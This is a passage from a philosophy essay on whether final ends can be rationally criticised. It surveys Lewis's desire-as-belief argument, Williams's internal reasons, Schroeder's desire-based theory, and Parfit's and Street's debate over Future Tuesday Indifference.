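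Lewis gave this simple form of the argument in his second paper on the subject (1996), where he called his original proof "needlessly complicated". In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) describe anyone who accepts the thesis as epistemically paralysed, because she cannot revise her beliefs in the standard way without breaking the match between belief and desire.

Graham Oddie denied that the argument was sound, but thought that if it were, it would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out that it would be just as awkward for many subjectivists. A subjectivist who thinks value depends entirely on what people want might still expect a rational person to want things to the extent that she thinks they would satisfy her considered desires. If A° means that A would satisfy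 those desires, the proof works in the same way against this view. They add that the thesis the proof targets is about what rationality requires, so a Humean about motivation, such as Smith, can accept it. The proof therefore does little to support Humeans against their opponents, even if it is sound.

### Ways out, and what they cost

Huw Price proposed a small change in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). On his version, V(A) = P(A° given A), so you want Meane to get the job to the extent that you would think it good if you learned that he had. This is consistent, because learning A makes no difference to a probability that is already conditional on A. But it weakens the link between belief and desire. After your colleague's remark, you are two-thirds confident that it would be good if Meane got the job, yet you want it only to degree 1/2.

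Lewis's 1996 paper replied that Price's version amounts to another thesis, V(A) = P(G given A), where G is the claim that something objectively good happens. He called this "Desire by Necessity". On this view, all rational people have the same ultimate desire and differ only in how they think the world might satisfy it. Lewis said this was a form of anti-Humeanism, but not the right one. Campbell (2017) explains in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis's intended opponent believed that desires follow from beliefs about the good, but allowed that equally rational and well-informed people might value different things.

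Campbell also notes that Lewis did not try to refute Desire by Necessity, and even called it comparatively unproblematic. For the question of final ends, this is the most important point in the exchange. Desire by Necessity holds that reason gives everyone the same ultimate end, which instrumentalists deny, and Lewis's theorem does not refute it. The mathematics does not support it either, since the formula is just as consistent if G is "there are at least a million paperclips".

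Campbell himself objects that Lewis begs the question. He argues that anyone who accepts the original thesis must treat A° as a disguised conditional claim, whose probability equals the probability of a good outcome given A. A and A° would then not be separate facts that could vary freely, whereas in the table they do. He concedes that Lewis could fall back on his own earlier, disputed proof that no claim can have this property.

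John Broome replies in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) that a rational person wants things to the extent of their expected goodness, which requires no separate belief that A is good. Suppose you think a new job has a 30 per cent chance of turning out very well, at 9 out of 10 for goodness, and will otherwise be mediocre, at 4. Its expected goodness is 5.5, so you should want it to that degree. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this, and that neither needs Lewis's thesis. Williams identifies the drawback in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010). On Broome's account, only beliefs about how good complete outcomes are have a guaranteed connection with desire, but an anti-Humean would naturally want to say that believing it good to give this money to charity can move someone to give it.

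Even Broome's thesis may be untenable. Nissan-Rozen (2015) proved in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* that the thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it is consistent with decision theory as long as the content of claims about value is not fixed.

Hájek and Pettit defend a similar reply. If "A is good" means something like "I approve of A", the claim it expresses can change with a person's attitudes. The proof assumes that A° stays the same throughout, so it fails. Lewis thought this too easy a victory for any anti-Humean to celebrate. The reply also implies that if I say hiring Meane would be good and you say it wouldn't, we are each reporting our own attitudes and may not disagree about any fact. Hájek and Pettit acknowledge that this consequence is awkward but do not think it decisive.

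Other critics reject Invariance. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, first strengthened Lewis's result and then suggested that the anti-Humean could escape it by adopting causal decision theory. Jeffrey's V measures how welcome the news of A would be, whereas the causal measure depends on what would happen if A were true. For example, if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald *hadn't* shot him, Kennedy would probably have lived. On the causal measure, learning A can change how desirable A is. Defenders of this reply must say that what we want and what is worth choosing always coincide, which Lewis denied. Williams also shows that on the popular formulations of causal decision theory the problem returns for people who are certain how the relevant causes work, since the two measures then agree. Byrne and Hájek also suggested that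 the refutation may apply only to absurdly idealised agents, or that decision theory may be unable to express what anti-Humeans believe. Either escape would protect the anti-Humean only by making the formal argument irrelevant to her.

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) blame the conflict between the desire-as-belief thesis and Invariance on the odd thing your colleague told you, which mixes fact and value. They show that if a person's beliefs about facts are independent of her beliefs about values, and she learns only facts, the thesis and Invariance can both hold for purely factual claims. But then nothing she learns can change her view of whether something is good. This is hard to accept in ordinary cases. If you found out that Meane bullied his students, you would become less confident that hiring him would be good. Bradley and List think the least objectionable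 version of the thesis applies only to outcomes described in complete factual detail. Where facts and values are correlated, they would give up Invariance, since it is no surprise if learning that something is true changes how good we think it is.

Bradley and Stefánsson go further and argue that Invariance is inconsistent with the standard formulation of Jeffrey's own theory. In that formulation, anything you are already certain of has a desirability of zero, because it is no longer news. If you badly want Meane to get the job and then learn that he has, V(A) drops to zero. Their argument removes a premise of Lewis's proof but does not rescue the thesis he attacked. Without assuming Invariance, they refute every version of that thesis with only two levels of goodness. The versions they defend have many levels and are much closer to Broome's.

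### Ends as inputs

These formal results all take some preferences or values as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities summarise preferences the agent already has, and Lewis's argument holds fixed how good or bad each complete outcome is. In his argument about Maurice, Broome adds that someone must also decide what counts as the same outcome. Given these inputs, a formal result can show that certain attitudes are inconsistent with each other, or that a strange end is compatible with perfect coherence, but it cannot show that the inputs are justified. Some AI designs make use of this dependence on outside inputs by leaving the utility function replaceable.

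Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, treats this as a defect. If instrumentalism is true, then someone who spends his evenings howling at the moon, or John Rawls's man who wants only to count blades of grass, is rational by default as long as he pursues that end effectively. Piper finds this incredible. She also sees a problem for philosophers who try to justify a moral theory by showing that any rational chooser would adopt it, whatever her ends. If the theory serves anyone's ends, it presumably serves immoral ones too. If these philosophers assume instead that the chooser is benevolent, the justification no longer applies to everyone.

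A Humean can accept these consequences, and Piper's examples won't persuade him that he has made a mistake. But he can't appeal to the axioms for support, because they don't test ends. Similarly, the axioms of probability and belief don't test whether a belief fits the evidence. Someone could satisfy them while being almost certain that the moon is hollow, as long as he made all his other beliefs consistent with this. We would still say that he was wrong to believe it, because he had ignored the evidence. Wanting only paperclips is a comparable mistake only if something counts for or against ends as evidence does for beliefs, and whether anything does depends on what reasons are.

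## Whether reasons depend on what an agent wants

Realists about reasons think some facts count for or against ends much as evidence counts for or against beliefs. If they are right, the collector could have a reason to stop even if stopping would serve nothing she cares about. Desire-based theorists deny that she could have such a reason.

Much of the debate goes back to Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979). Williams pointed out that the sentence "she has a reason to stop" has two interpretations. On the internal interpretation, it is false unless she has some motive that stopping would serve. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams argued that external statements are false, or incoherent, or a misleading way of putting something else. Philosophers call his view reasons internalism.

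### What Williams counted as deliberation

A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams held that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, even though his desire and belief would explain his doing so just as they would if the bottle held gin. Williams thought that a statement about someone's reasons also concerns his rationality, and that he should be able to discover those reasons for himself by deliberating. A desire therefore gives a person no reason if it rests on a false belief, or if he is wrong about what would satisfy it. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If there is gin in the cupboard behind him, the man has a reason to open it.

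Williams called the motives from which deliberation starts a person's "subjective motivational set". It contains her desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to value some things over others, none of which has to be selfish. He also understood deliberation broadly. It includes looking for the most pleasant way to get what one wants, fitting several aims together by pursuing them in a certain order, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make for an entertaining evening. It also includes imagination. A man who longs to keep a lighthouse may lose the desire once he pictures the winters. Williams saw "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". In later work he held that someone has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from her motivational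 set.

Williams therefore gives instrumentalists little support. He said that we can define notions of rationality that go beyond means and ends, and denied only that we can define one on which what is rational for a person is independent of her existing motives. The collector might therefore have a reason to stop even though she wants bottle tops more than anything. Perhaps she is fond of her brother and has never let herself notice how rarely she sees him. If thinking clearly about this would lead her to put the collection away, she already has a reason to do so. If no amount of clear thinking would, Williams has to say that she has no reason, but he stressed that we seldom know this about anyone. When we say that a man has a reason to take his medicine, even though he insists he has no interest in his health, we may be assuming that at some level he wants to be well.

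### From explaining action to denying external reasons

Williams's main example comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivational set would lead him to enlist however well he deliberated. His family might still say that there is a reason for him to do it. Williams argued against them roughly as follows:

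1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain his enlisting.
2. An external reason can't explain this by itself, because it is supposed to exist even while Owen has no motivation to enlist.
3. Owen's *belief* that family honour is a reason to enlist could explain it. But once he has that belief he has a suitable motive, so the reason is now internal. To find out what an external reason would be, we have to ask how he could come to the belief in the first place.
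4. Stirring speeches might do it, but the defender of external reasons needs Owen to be considering the matter correctly. So the claim must be that if he deliberated rationally he would come to be motivated, whatever his motives were at the start.
5. Deliberation has to start from some motive. If Owen could reach the new motive from his old ones, the reason was internal all along. If he couldn't, he has nothing to deliberate from.

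Readers disagree about how the first step is supposed to work. Many think Williams relied on the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that only desires make motivation possible. If reasons must be able to motivate, it follows that reasons require desires. Stephen Finlay and Mark Schroeder point out in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on internal and external reasons that this argument works only if "able to motivate" changes meaning partway through. It is plausible that a reason must be able to motivate someone who is rational or virtuous, but a person's actual desires limit only what could move her as she is. Finlay reads Williams as saying that a reason just *is* whatever would explain a person's action if she deliberated soundly and without error. That version doesn't need the Humean theory. But an opponent can reply that a reason to enlist would explain why enlisting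 is a good thing to do, not why anyone enlists.

John McDowell disputed the fourth step. He agreed that Owen must come to see the matter correctly, but denied that Owen must do so by deliberating from his existing motives. He might need something more like a conversion. Suppose a woman hears a certain kind of music as noise, and after a year of living with someone who plays it, she begins to hear what is good in it. No argument from her earlier tastes would have brought about this change, yet it seems natural to say that the music was worth listening to all along.

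But Owen's family could convert him too, so McDowell needs some way to tell a conversion that lets a person see reasons he already had from one that merely changes him. He appeals to how a virtuous person would see things. Williams objected that this gives the wrong results, because people who fall short of virtue have reasons that virtuous people lack. In an example of Gary Watson's, a squash player has just lost and is so angry that he may hit his opponent in the face with his racquet if he crosses the court to shake hands. He has a reason to stay where he is that a better man would lack. (Williams's own view has a similar problem with reasons that people have because they can't deliberate soundly.) Michael Smith's solution is to ask what the player's fully rational self would want the actual, angry player to do. This deals with the squash player, but it leaves open whether everyone's fully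 rational self would want the same things. Smith thought that they would, but Richard Joyce replied that what people would want once fully rational depends on what they wanted before.

### Reasons without desires

Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon reject Williams's translation of claims about an agent's reasons into claims about what she would want if she deliberated. When they say that someone has a reason to do something, they mean that some fact counts in favour of her doing it, and they don't think we can explain this relation in other terms. Robertson notes that philosophers typically take a reason to be a relation between a fact, an agent and an action. Desire-based theorists can accept this, but unlike Parfit and Scanlon, they think that something about the agent's desires makes the relation hold.

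Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, gives an example that favours the realists. Annabel has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She feeds the child only when his crying disturbs her or when she fears prosecution. It is hard to deny that she has a reason to feed him anyway, and therefore a reason to buy food. Raz agrees with Darwall that adopting an end does not by itself create a reason. He assumes that a thing's value gives everyone a reason to respect it and engage with it, but this does not require everyone to have the same ends. Annabel has a reason to read Conrad and a reason to read Hardy, and may spend her evenings on either.

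A follower of Williams would say that Annabel is a terrible mother but may have no reason to change. Williams added that blame can sometimes create the missing reason. If she wants other people's respect, their readiness to blame her gives her a motive to feed her child. This seems to misidentify the reason to feed him, which is that he is hungry.

Realists need to explain how we know about such reasons. We don't see or hear them, and Owen's family may be as certain of theirs as we are of Annabel's. Williams suspected that talk of external reasons was often "bluff", meaning that speakers claimed the authority of reason but couldn't say what error the other person had made. Value-based theorists can reply that a claim about reasons is only as plausible as the matching claim about what is valuable, so if military glory is worth little, Owen's family are wrong. This is a fair answer to the charge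 that any claim about reasons is as good as any other, but it doesn't explain how people find out what is valuable. Scanlon compares the method to that of mathematics, in which we reason about principles and cases until they fit together, but mathematicians agree far more often than people do about value.

Realists must also explain why facts about what we ought to do should matter to us. Korsgaard models her argument on Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts the premises of a valid argument but will not draw the conclusion, however many further premises he accepts. Similarly, a sceptic can accept that there is a fact about what she ought to do and ask why she should apply it to her own actions. If the realist answers with another fact of the same kind, she can ask again. Realists reply that someone who asks why she should do what she has most reason to do hasn't understood the words. That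 may answer the sceptic, but it doesn't explain why people so often respond to reasons. A desire-based theory explains this easily, since it holds that people who have a reason to act already want something that the action would serve.

The comparison with belief helps realists. A husband who believes, against all the evidence, that his wife is faithful has reason to doubt it, although he would much rather not. Few people find it mysterious that the evidence gives him this reason. Internalists can say that anyone who forms beliefs at all has something like a desire for truth, or that belief by its nature aims at truth while action aims at satisfying desires. The second answer would justify treating belief and action differently, but a realist has no reason to accept it without a further argument.

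### Ronnie, Bradley and the party

In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder defends a desire-based theory designed to meet the objection about Annabel. He begins with two men invited to a party. Ronnie likes to dance, and Bradley can't stand being around it. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away, and the difference seems to come from their psychology. If some reasons depend on desires, the simplest hypothesis is that they all do. Schroeder proposes, roughly, that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote the object of one of her desires.

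Opponents can explain in other ways why Ronnie has a reason to go to the party and Bradley doesn't. Perhaps it is because Ronnie would enjoy the party and Bradley would not. Or perhaps everyone has a standing reason to do what they want, which doesn't depend on wanting anything, and the two men have to do different things to comply with it. Schroeder argues against the second kind of explanation. The first is harder to test because nearly everybody wants to enjoy themselves.

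The usual objection to desire-based theories is that they yield too few reasons. If you are going to Israel in six months and will regret not knowing any Hebrew, you have a reason to start learning now, even if you don't yet care about the trip or the regret. The problem is sharper in moral cases, where three claims are each attractive: some acts are wrong whatever a person wants; if an act is wrong for someone, she has a reason not to do it; and she has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve a desire she has. These can't all be true if someone can lack every relevant desire. J. L. Mackie rejected the first claim, and Philippa Foot rejected the second in the 1970s.

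Schroeder tries to keep all three. He suggests that some actions would promote any desire, so everybody has a reason to do them. Such a reason would depend on having some desire but not on having any particular one, so a person could lose almost all her desires and keep the reason. Knowing the truth about one's surroundings is a promising candidate, since it is useful for collecting bottle tops and for almost everything else. Helping a stranger is less promising. A grateful stranger might save bottle tops for the collector, but that would seem to give her only a very weak reason to help. Schroeder answers that a reason's weight depends on how much weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, not on the strength of the desire behind it. He thinks reasons that everyone shares settle how much weight is correct.

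Even if Schroeder is right about weight, he still has to show that the shared moral reasons exist. Some possible sets of desires seem to give a person no reason to keep a promise to someone who cannot retaliate, or to confess to a crime for which someone else has been convicted. In their encyclopedia entry, Schroeder and Finlay themselves call it reasonable to be pessimistic that the strategy can account for all the reasons we ordinarily recognise. Tristram McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder’s Hypotheticalism* (2012), argues that Schroeder's account of shared reasons cannot work.

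The opposite complaint is that desire-based theories yield too many reasons. If a man wants to drink a saucer of mud, or to turn on every radio he passes, these theories imply that he has a reason to do it. This is no objection to Williams, who said only that reasons require a suitable motive, not that every motive supplies one. Schroeder accepts that there are such reasons and explains why they sound absurd. For example, he thinks you have a reason to eat your car, because it contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, but this reason is so weak, and the reasons against so strong, that mentioning it would be misleading. Value-based theorists sometimes need the same defence, for example if they think that relieving hunger is worthwhile, since suicide would relieve it. But Schroeder needs it much more often, because to find a reason for everyone to help strangers, he has to count very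 slight ways of promoting a desire, and counting these also produces more reasons for absurd acts like drinking mud.

### Whether instrumentalism is the default view

Instrumentalists often regard their position as modest. Everybody agrees that rational people take means to their ends, so instrumentalists think anyone who adds requirements about the ends themselves should have to defend them. Thomas Schmidt argues against this in *Instrumentalism about Practical Reason: Not by Default* (2016), on the grounds that a theory that forbids fewer ends will permit and require more means.

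Suppose that Tom wants, for its own sake, to ruin his neighbour's garden, and can do it only by spreading salt there. A critic of his end says that he ought to drop it and has no obligation to buy salt. An instrumentalist finds nothing wrong with the end. She says that Tom may buy the salt, and must do so as long as he keeps the end. Each makes a demand that the other rejects, so neither view simply adds requirements to the other.

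An instrumentalist could fall back on the wide-scope requirement, under which Tom must either buy the salt or give up his end. The critic can accept that too, and then the instrumentalist has the shorter list of requirements. But this version does not require Tom to buy the salt, and it leaves open whether he has any reason to. Anyone who claims that he has such a reason, or that no further requirements apply to him, goes beyond what both sides accept and needs an argument.

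*Practical Nihilism* describes a related argument by Korsgaard, which places instrumentalism between Kant's view and nihilism, the view that there are no practical reasons. She argues that any reason to move from nihilism to instrumentalism is also a reason to go on to accept categorical reasons, and that a nihilist can raise any instrumentalist objection to Kant against instrumentalism itself. James Dreier has tried to show that the means-end requirement is special, because someone who refused to draw conclusions about means could not be given reasons for anything. Even if he is right, this shows only that people need the capacity to draw such conclusions in order to respond to reasons, and leaves open which reasons there are.

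### Having no reason, and being irrational

Neither the man who drinks the petrol nor Lois with her contaminated fish is irrational, because neither knows the facts. It also seems possible for a person to know the facts, ignore a strong reason, and still not be irrational. Williams thought that defenders of external reasons overlooked this. We can call someone cruel, selfish or imprudent for being unmoved, but he saw no basis for also calling her irrational. He wrote that the egoist's trouble "is not characteristically irrationality".

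Scanlon largely agrees about the word "irrational", although he believes such reasons exist. He calls people irrational when they fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be reasons. If Annabel sees nothing in her child's hunger that calls for action, she is badly mistaken but not irrational in this sense. She would be irrational if she judged that his hunger was a decisive reason to feed him and still did nothing. Parfit uses the word more widely. He thinks someone who knows the relevant facts can be irrational in failing to respond to the reasons those facts clearly and decisively give her, even if she has no views about reasons. Parfit offers the example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Lord (2013) also ties rationality to reasons, but only to those a person is at least in a position to know.

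On Parfit's or Lord's view, whether the collector is irrational depends on how clear the reasons against collecting are from her perspective. She could reasonably say they are not very clear, since many sane people collect things.

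## Thought experiments about strange final ends

Philosophers who want a clearer case than collecting bottle tops have invented people with much stranger ends. They stipulate that the person knows all the relevant facts and has coherent attitudes, then change one thing he wants for its own sake. If he still seems irrational, the fault must apparently lie in that end, because the case rules out ignorance and incoherence.

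Real people make poor test cases. Piper mentions Howard Hughes, who in his last years wanted to lie drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films and piling up land and money. She calls each of these ends patently irrational. But Hughes was dependent on narcotics and probably mentally ill, so we may be reacting to his illness rather than to what he wanted. A philosopher can instead invent someone and stipulate that he is healthy, but a final end is hard to change on its own. What someone wants affects what he enjoys, notices and regrets, and if the philosopher doesn't say how these have changed too, readers will fill them in from their own lives.

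### Mud, radios, grass and cruelty

In *Intention*, Anscombe suggested telling someone that you want a saucer of mud and, when he asks what for, replying that you just want it. If he took you seriously, he would try to find out what you saw in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or it delights you, or you would like to have something to call your own. Anscombe thought that any answer of this kind would do, but that without one he could not understand your claim to want the mud. Her conclusion was about what it is to want something, and it sets a very low standard for ends. The bottle-top collector meets it if she likes the look of bottle tops.

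Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993) describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn concluded that this disposition gives the man no reason at all to turn on radios. On Smith's account the man has a desire, since he is disposed to make the world fit it. Quinn was arguing against the idea that such a disposition can by itself make an action reasonable. He thought a desire could do this only if the person saw something good in its object. A Humean might reply that desires normally involve more than a disposition to act. If the man takes no pleasure in the thought of a playing radio and isn't disappointed when one breaks, he seems to have a compulsion rather than an end.

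In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems but enjoys only counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls said that we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis. But if the man simply enjoyed this and nothing else, and nobody could change him, Rawls held that a rational plan for his life would centre on counting grass, and that counting grass would be good for him. Piper finds the man's end obviously irrational but leaves out his enjoyment, and this omission may explain some of the disagreement.

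Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer as much as possible. He used the example in 1999 against Korsgaard, to argue that consistency alone does not rule out even the worst ends. Gibbard could still condemn Caligula without finding an error in his reasoning. He holds that to call an action rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it, and we can accept norms that forbid anyone, including Caligula, to be cruel.

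### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The best-known case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit concluded that the man's pattern of concern is irrational, because the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

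Parfit used "irrational" for anything open to rational criticism, which is broader than the ordinary meaning. But he exempted simple likes and dislikes, such as loving cold showers, or being unable to bear the squeak of chalk while not minding very similar squeaks. He thought preferences *among* pains and pleasures could most plausibly be called irrational, such as preferring the worse of two pains for no reason. Someone who chose the worse pain as a penance, or to toughen himself, would have a reason.

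In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit acknowledged that some people think this attitude too crazy to discuss. He replied that it resembles the common habit of caring less about pain that is further in the future, but is more obviously arbitrary. His book offers an intermediate case, a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks eleven months from now. If we can criticise him for drawing an arbitrary line, we can criticise the Tuesday man too.

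The comparison is fair, but it limits what the case can prove. Both men care about their own pain but disregard some of it because of its date. Parfit makes the same complaint about an imaginary altruist who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. Yet Parfit allows that someone with no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. His criticism therefore depends on a person caring about some things and not others of the same kind, so it does not apply to a man who counts every blade of grass with the same devotion, or to an agent that values all paperclips equally.

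To criticise ends like those, Parfit needs his other claim, that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. He supports it with the example of a man who simply wants to suffer great pain in the future, although he knows that he will hate it and that it won't ease his guilt or benefit him in any other way. Most people would call that desire irrational. It is much less clear that counting grass is in no respect worth wanting, especially if the counter enjoys it.

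### The Tuesday man as a test of coherence

Parfit's man may have a fault that an instrumentalist can also recognise. Suppose that by default he will suffer mild pain on Wednesday. On Monday a dealer offers him agony on Tuesday instead, for £1, and he pays, since he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. On Tuesday, as the surgeon picks up the scalpel, he cares about his pain again. The dealer offers to exchange the agony for Wednesday's mild pain, for another £1, and he pays. He now faces exactly what he faced at the start and is £2 poorer. (If he starts to mind only when the pain begins, he will have had some of the agony as well.)

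Like the money pump that caught Maurice, these exchanges count against a combination of preferences. But Maurice had all his preferences at once, whereas the Tuesday man's change between Monday and Tuesday. Many sensible people do something similar. A woman might pay every Sunday evening for a swim at dawn, then pay at dawn to cancel it. She has a problem, but nobody would infer that it is irrational to want to swim. If the Tuesday man foresees what he will do, he can avoid paying twice for nothing by refusing Monday's offer, or by accepting it and telling the surgeon to ignore his pleas on Tuesday. If he does the latter, he loses only the first £1, but he suffers the agony.

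We can repair the case by removing the change of preference. We could make the man care about Tuesdays all week, which removes the strange end, or make him indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. In the second case he has no wish to reverse Monday's exchange, so the dealer can sell him nothing more. The exchanges give us no reason to prefer one repair to the other. Parfit's objection never depended on them. He said that the date is no reason to prefer the worse pain, and this is just as plausible if the man's indifference lasts through Tuesday. But it is then less clear that he is in agony, since he is indifferent to his pain while he is having it.

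### Street's defence and a realist's reply

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) makes use of this uncertainty. Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends ultimately on that person's own values. She therefore has to accept that people with bizarre but perfectly coherent values, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, would have reason to act on those values. She argues that this sounds absurd only because philosophers describe such people in a line or two, and that when we fill in their psychology consistently, they seem alien but not mistaken.

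She begins by distinguishing two readings of Parfit's case. On the first, the man's concern for his suffering returns every Tuesday, so his earlier and later selves conflict. From Wednesday to Monday he plans to make his Tuesday self suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plan. We are right to think something has gone wrong, but this conflict explains our reaction.

On the steadier reading, the man, called Indy, goes through a regular cycle in which he becomes detached from pain on Tuesdays, perhaps because of an odd evolutionary history. He feels the sensation but it doesn't distress him, as might be true of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. The thought of Tuesday's pain doesn't trouble him before or after, either. When Indy books an operation for a Tuesday, he is doing much the same as we do when we book one for a day when the anaesthetist is available. He is very unlike us, but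 it is hard to say what mistake he is making.

Street treats Caligula in a similar way. Any human being with his ambition would almost certainly have other attachments that conflicted with it, and we probably imagine him with some of these. Without any of them, he would resemble an intelligent predator of another species more than a wicked emperor. Street accepts that such a creature would have most reason to torture people. He would not be overlooking anything, though we would have every reason to stop him and could call him monstrous.

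The essay *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without knowing the date, he might notice one day that he no longer minded pain and conclude that it must be Tuesday. He is responding to a change in how pain affects him, which only happens to coincide with Tuesdays. To test indifference to Tuesdays, we need a man whose psychology is the same every day and whose preferences concern Tuesday itself. If someone fooled this man about the date, pain on a Tuesday would torment him as it would on any other day.

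| Version of the man | On Tuesday itself | Can the dealer sell him both exchanges? | Does he suffer on Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's original | He minds the pain | Yes, unless he sees it coming | Yes |
| Street's Indy | He is detached from the pain, whatever day he thinks it is | No | Probably not much |
| The reply's version | He disregards the pain because he believes it is Tuesday | No, as long as he knows the date | Yes, if someone deceives him about the date |

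The essay then gives Indy a choice. A machine can give him the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary after making him believe it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering whenever it occurs and was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good objection to Indy as a defence of Parfit's man. It is weaker as an argument that a man who really is indifferent to Tuesdays must be irrational, because there *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* relies on his seeming irrational. Street could accept him as another coherent eccentric. Our reaction to the example may also have an explanation that doesn't require realism. Once the machine is running, the man thinks it is Wednesday and desperately wants the pain to stop. By choosing the pain,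 he has frustrated a desire that he did not have on Monday but was certain to have.

### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit returned to the subject by imagining someone who knows that a future event will cause him agony. Even after ideal deliberation, this person has no desire to avoid the agony, and the agony would not interfere with anything else he wants. Parfit argued that the person still has a reason to avoid it, that desire-based theories must deny this, and that they are therefore false.

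Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, notes that Parfit calls only this argument, of his three, decisive. It is harder to resist than the case of Annabel and her hungry child because many desire-based theorists are willing to say that a person might have no reason to be moral, but few want to say that she might have no reason to avoid agony. Sobel accepts that she has a reason to avoid agony but denies that this counts against desire-based theories.

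His reply starts from Parfit's own account of pain. Parfit thought that a painful sensation is bad only because the person having it dislikes it, and that nobody has any reason to like or dislike a sensation. The badness of agony therefore depends on the sufferer's attitude, which seems to support the view that reasons depend on desires. Parfit had two ways of resisting this conclusion.

One response was to deny that dislikes are desires. We can dislike only a sensation that we are having now, and nothing could fulfil a dislike. By contrast, we can want not to be in pain next week, and that desire would be fulfilled if the sensation never came or if we didn't mind it. Sobel answers that this distinguishes disliking a sensation from wanting not to have sensations one dislikes, but that disliking might be another kind of desire. If so, desire-based theories should take it especially seriously,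 because they usually give most authority to well-informed desires, and nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it. Sobel had already argued in *Pain for Objectivists* (2005) that neither Parfit nor Scanlon had provided a plausible alternative to a desire-based account of reasons of taste.

Parfit put more weight on timing. He took a desire-based theory to count only what a person wants now or would want now after informed deliberation, and the person facing agony doesn't want to avoid it. Sobel finds this definition surprisingly narrow. A desire-based theory could also count reasons we have now to provide for desires we will have later. Parfit's original Tuesday man would then have a reason not to book the operation for Tuesday, since on Tuesday he will be desperate for the pain to stop. So one can agree with Parfit's verdict about him without being a realist.

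But a theorist who counts future desires has to explain why they matter to someone who doesn't care about them now. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit develops a challenge from Henry Sidgwick. If I may ask why I should give up my own happiness for someone else's, I may also ask why I should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. A desire-based theorist typically says that another person's desires give me no reason to act unless I care about that person, and it is not obvious why my own later desires should be different. If the theorist answers that my later desires matter whether or not I care about them now, she accepts something very like the realist's claim, though only for a narrow range of cases. If she counts only present desires, she avoids the challenge but must say that the man facing agony has no reason to escape it.

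### Where the reaction comes from

Almost everyone who hears about the Tuesday man thinks something is wrong with him. One explanation is natural selection. Ancestors who avoided injury every day of the week would have left more descendants than those who made exceptions, so we would probably find the man absurd whether or not he had a reason to care. This does not show that we are wrong about him, since selection presumably also favoured people who could count, and nobody doubts arithmetic on that account. But an ancestor who saw three lions enter a cave and two come out did better by getting the sum right, which explains why selection would make us fairly reliable about sums. A similar explanation is harder to give for reasons, because fear of future pain would have been just as useful to our ancestors even if there were no facts about reasons.

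We may also fail to imagine the case as described. *The Politics of the Self* describes creatures whose lives consist of brief moments, each concerned only with itself, and admits that they are even harder to imagine than creatures who are indifferent to one another. Readers who try to picture the Tuesday man probably picture someone suppressing his dread of the operation. That man would be in conflict with himself, and we could criticise him without criticising any of his final ends.

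At other times people call an end irrational when they mean that they can't see the point of it. Parfit reports a claim that certain Japanese couples leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy. Dying because one is happy sounds mad until someone explains that such a couple may want their lives to end at the best point, before the ecstasy decays. Parfit thought this desire unusual but not clearly irrational. Street does much the same for her eccentrics. Failure to see the point explains our reaction to the saucer of mud and the radios well, but it explains our reaction to Caligula badly, because his cruelty is easy to understand. In his case we are more likely to be confusing irrationality with wickedness.

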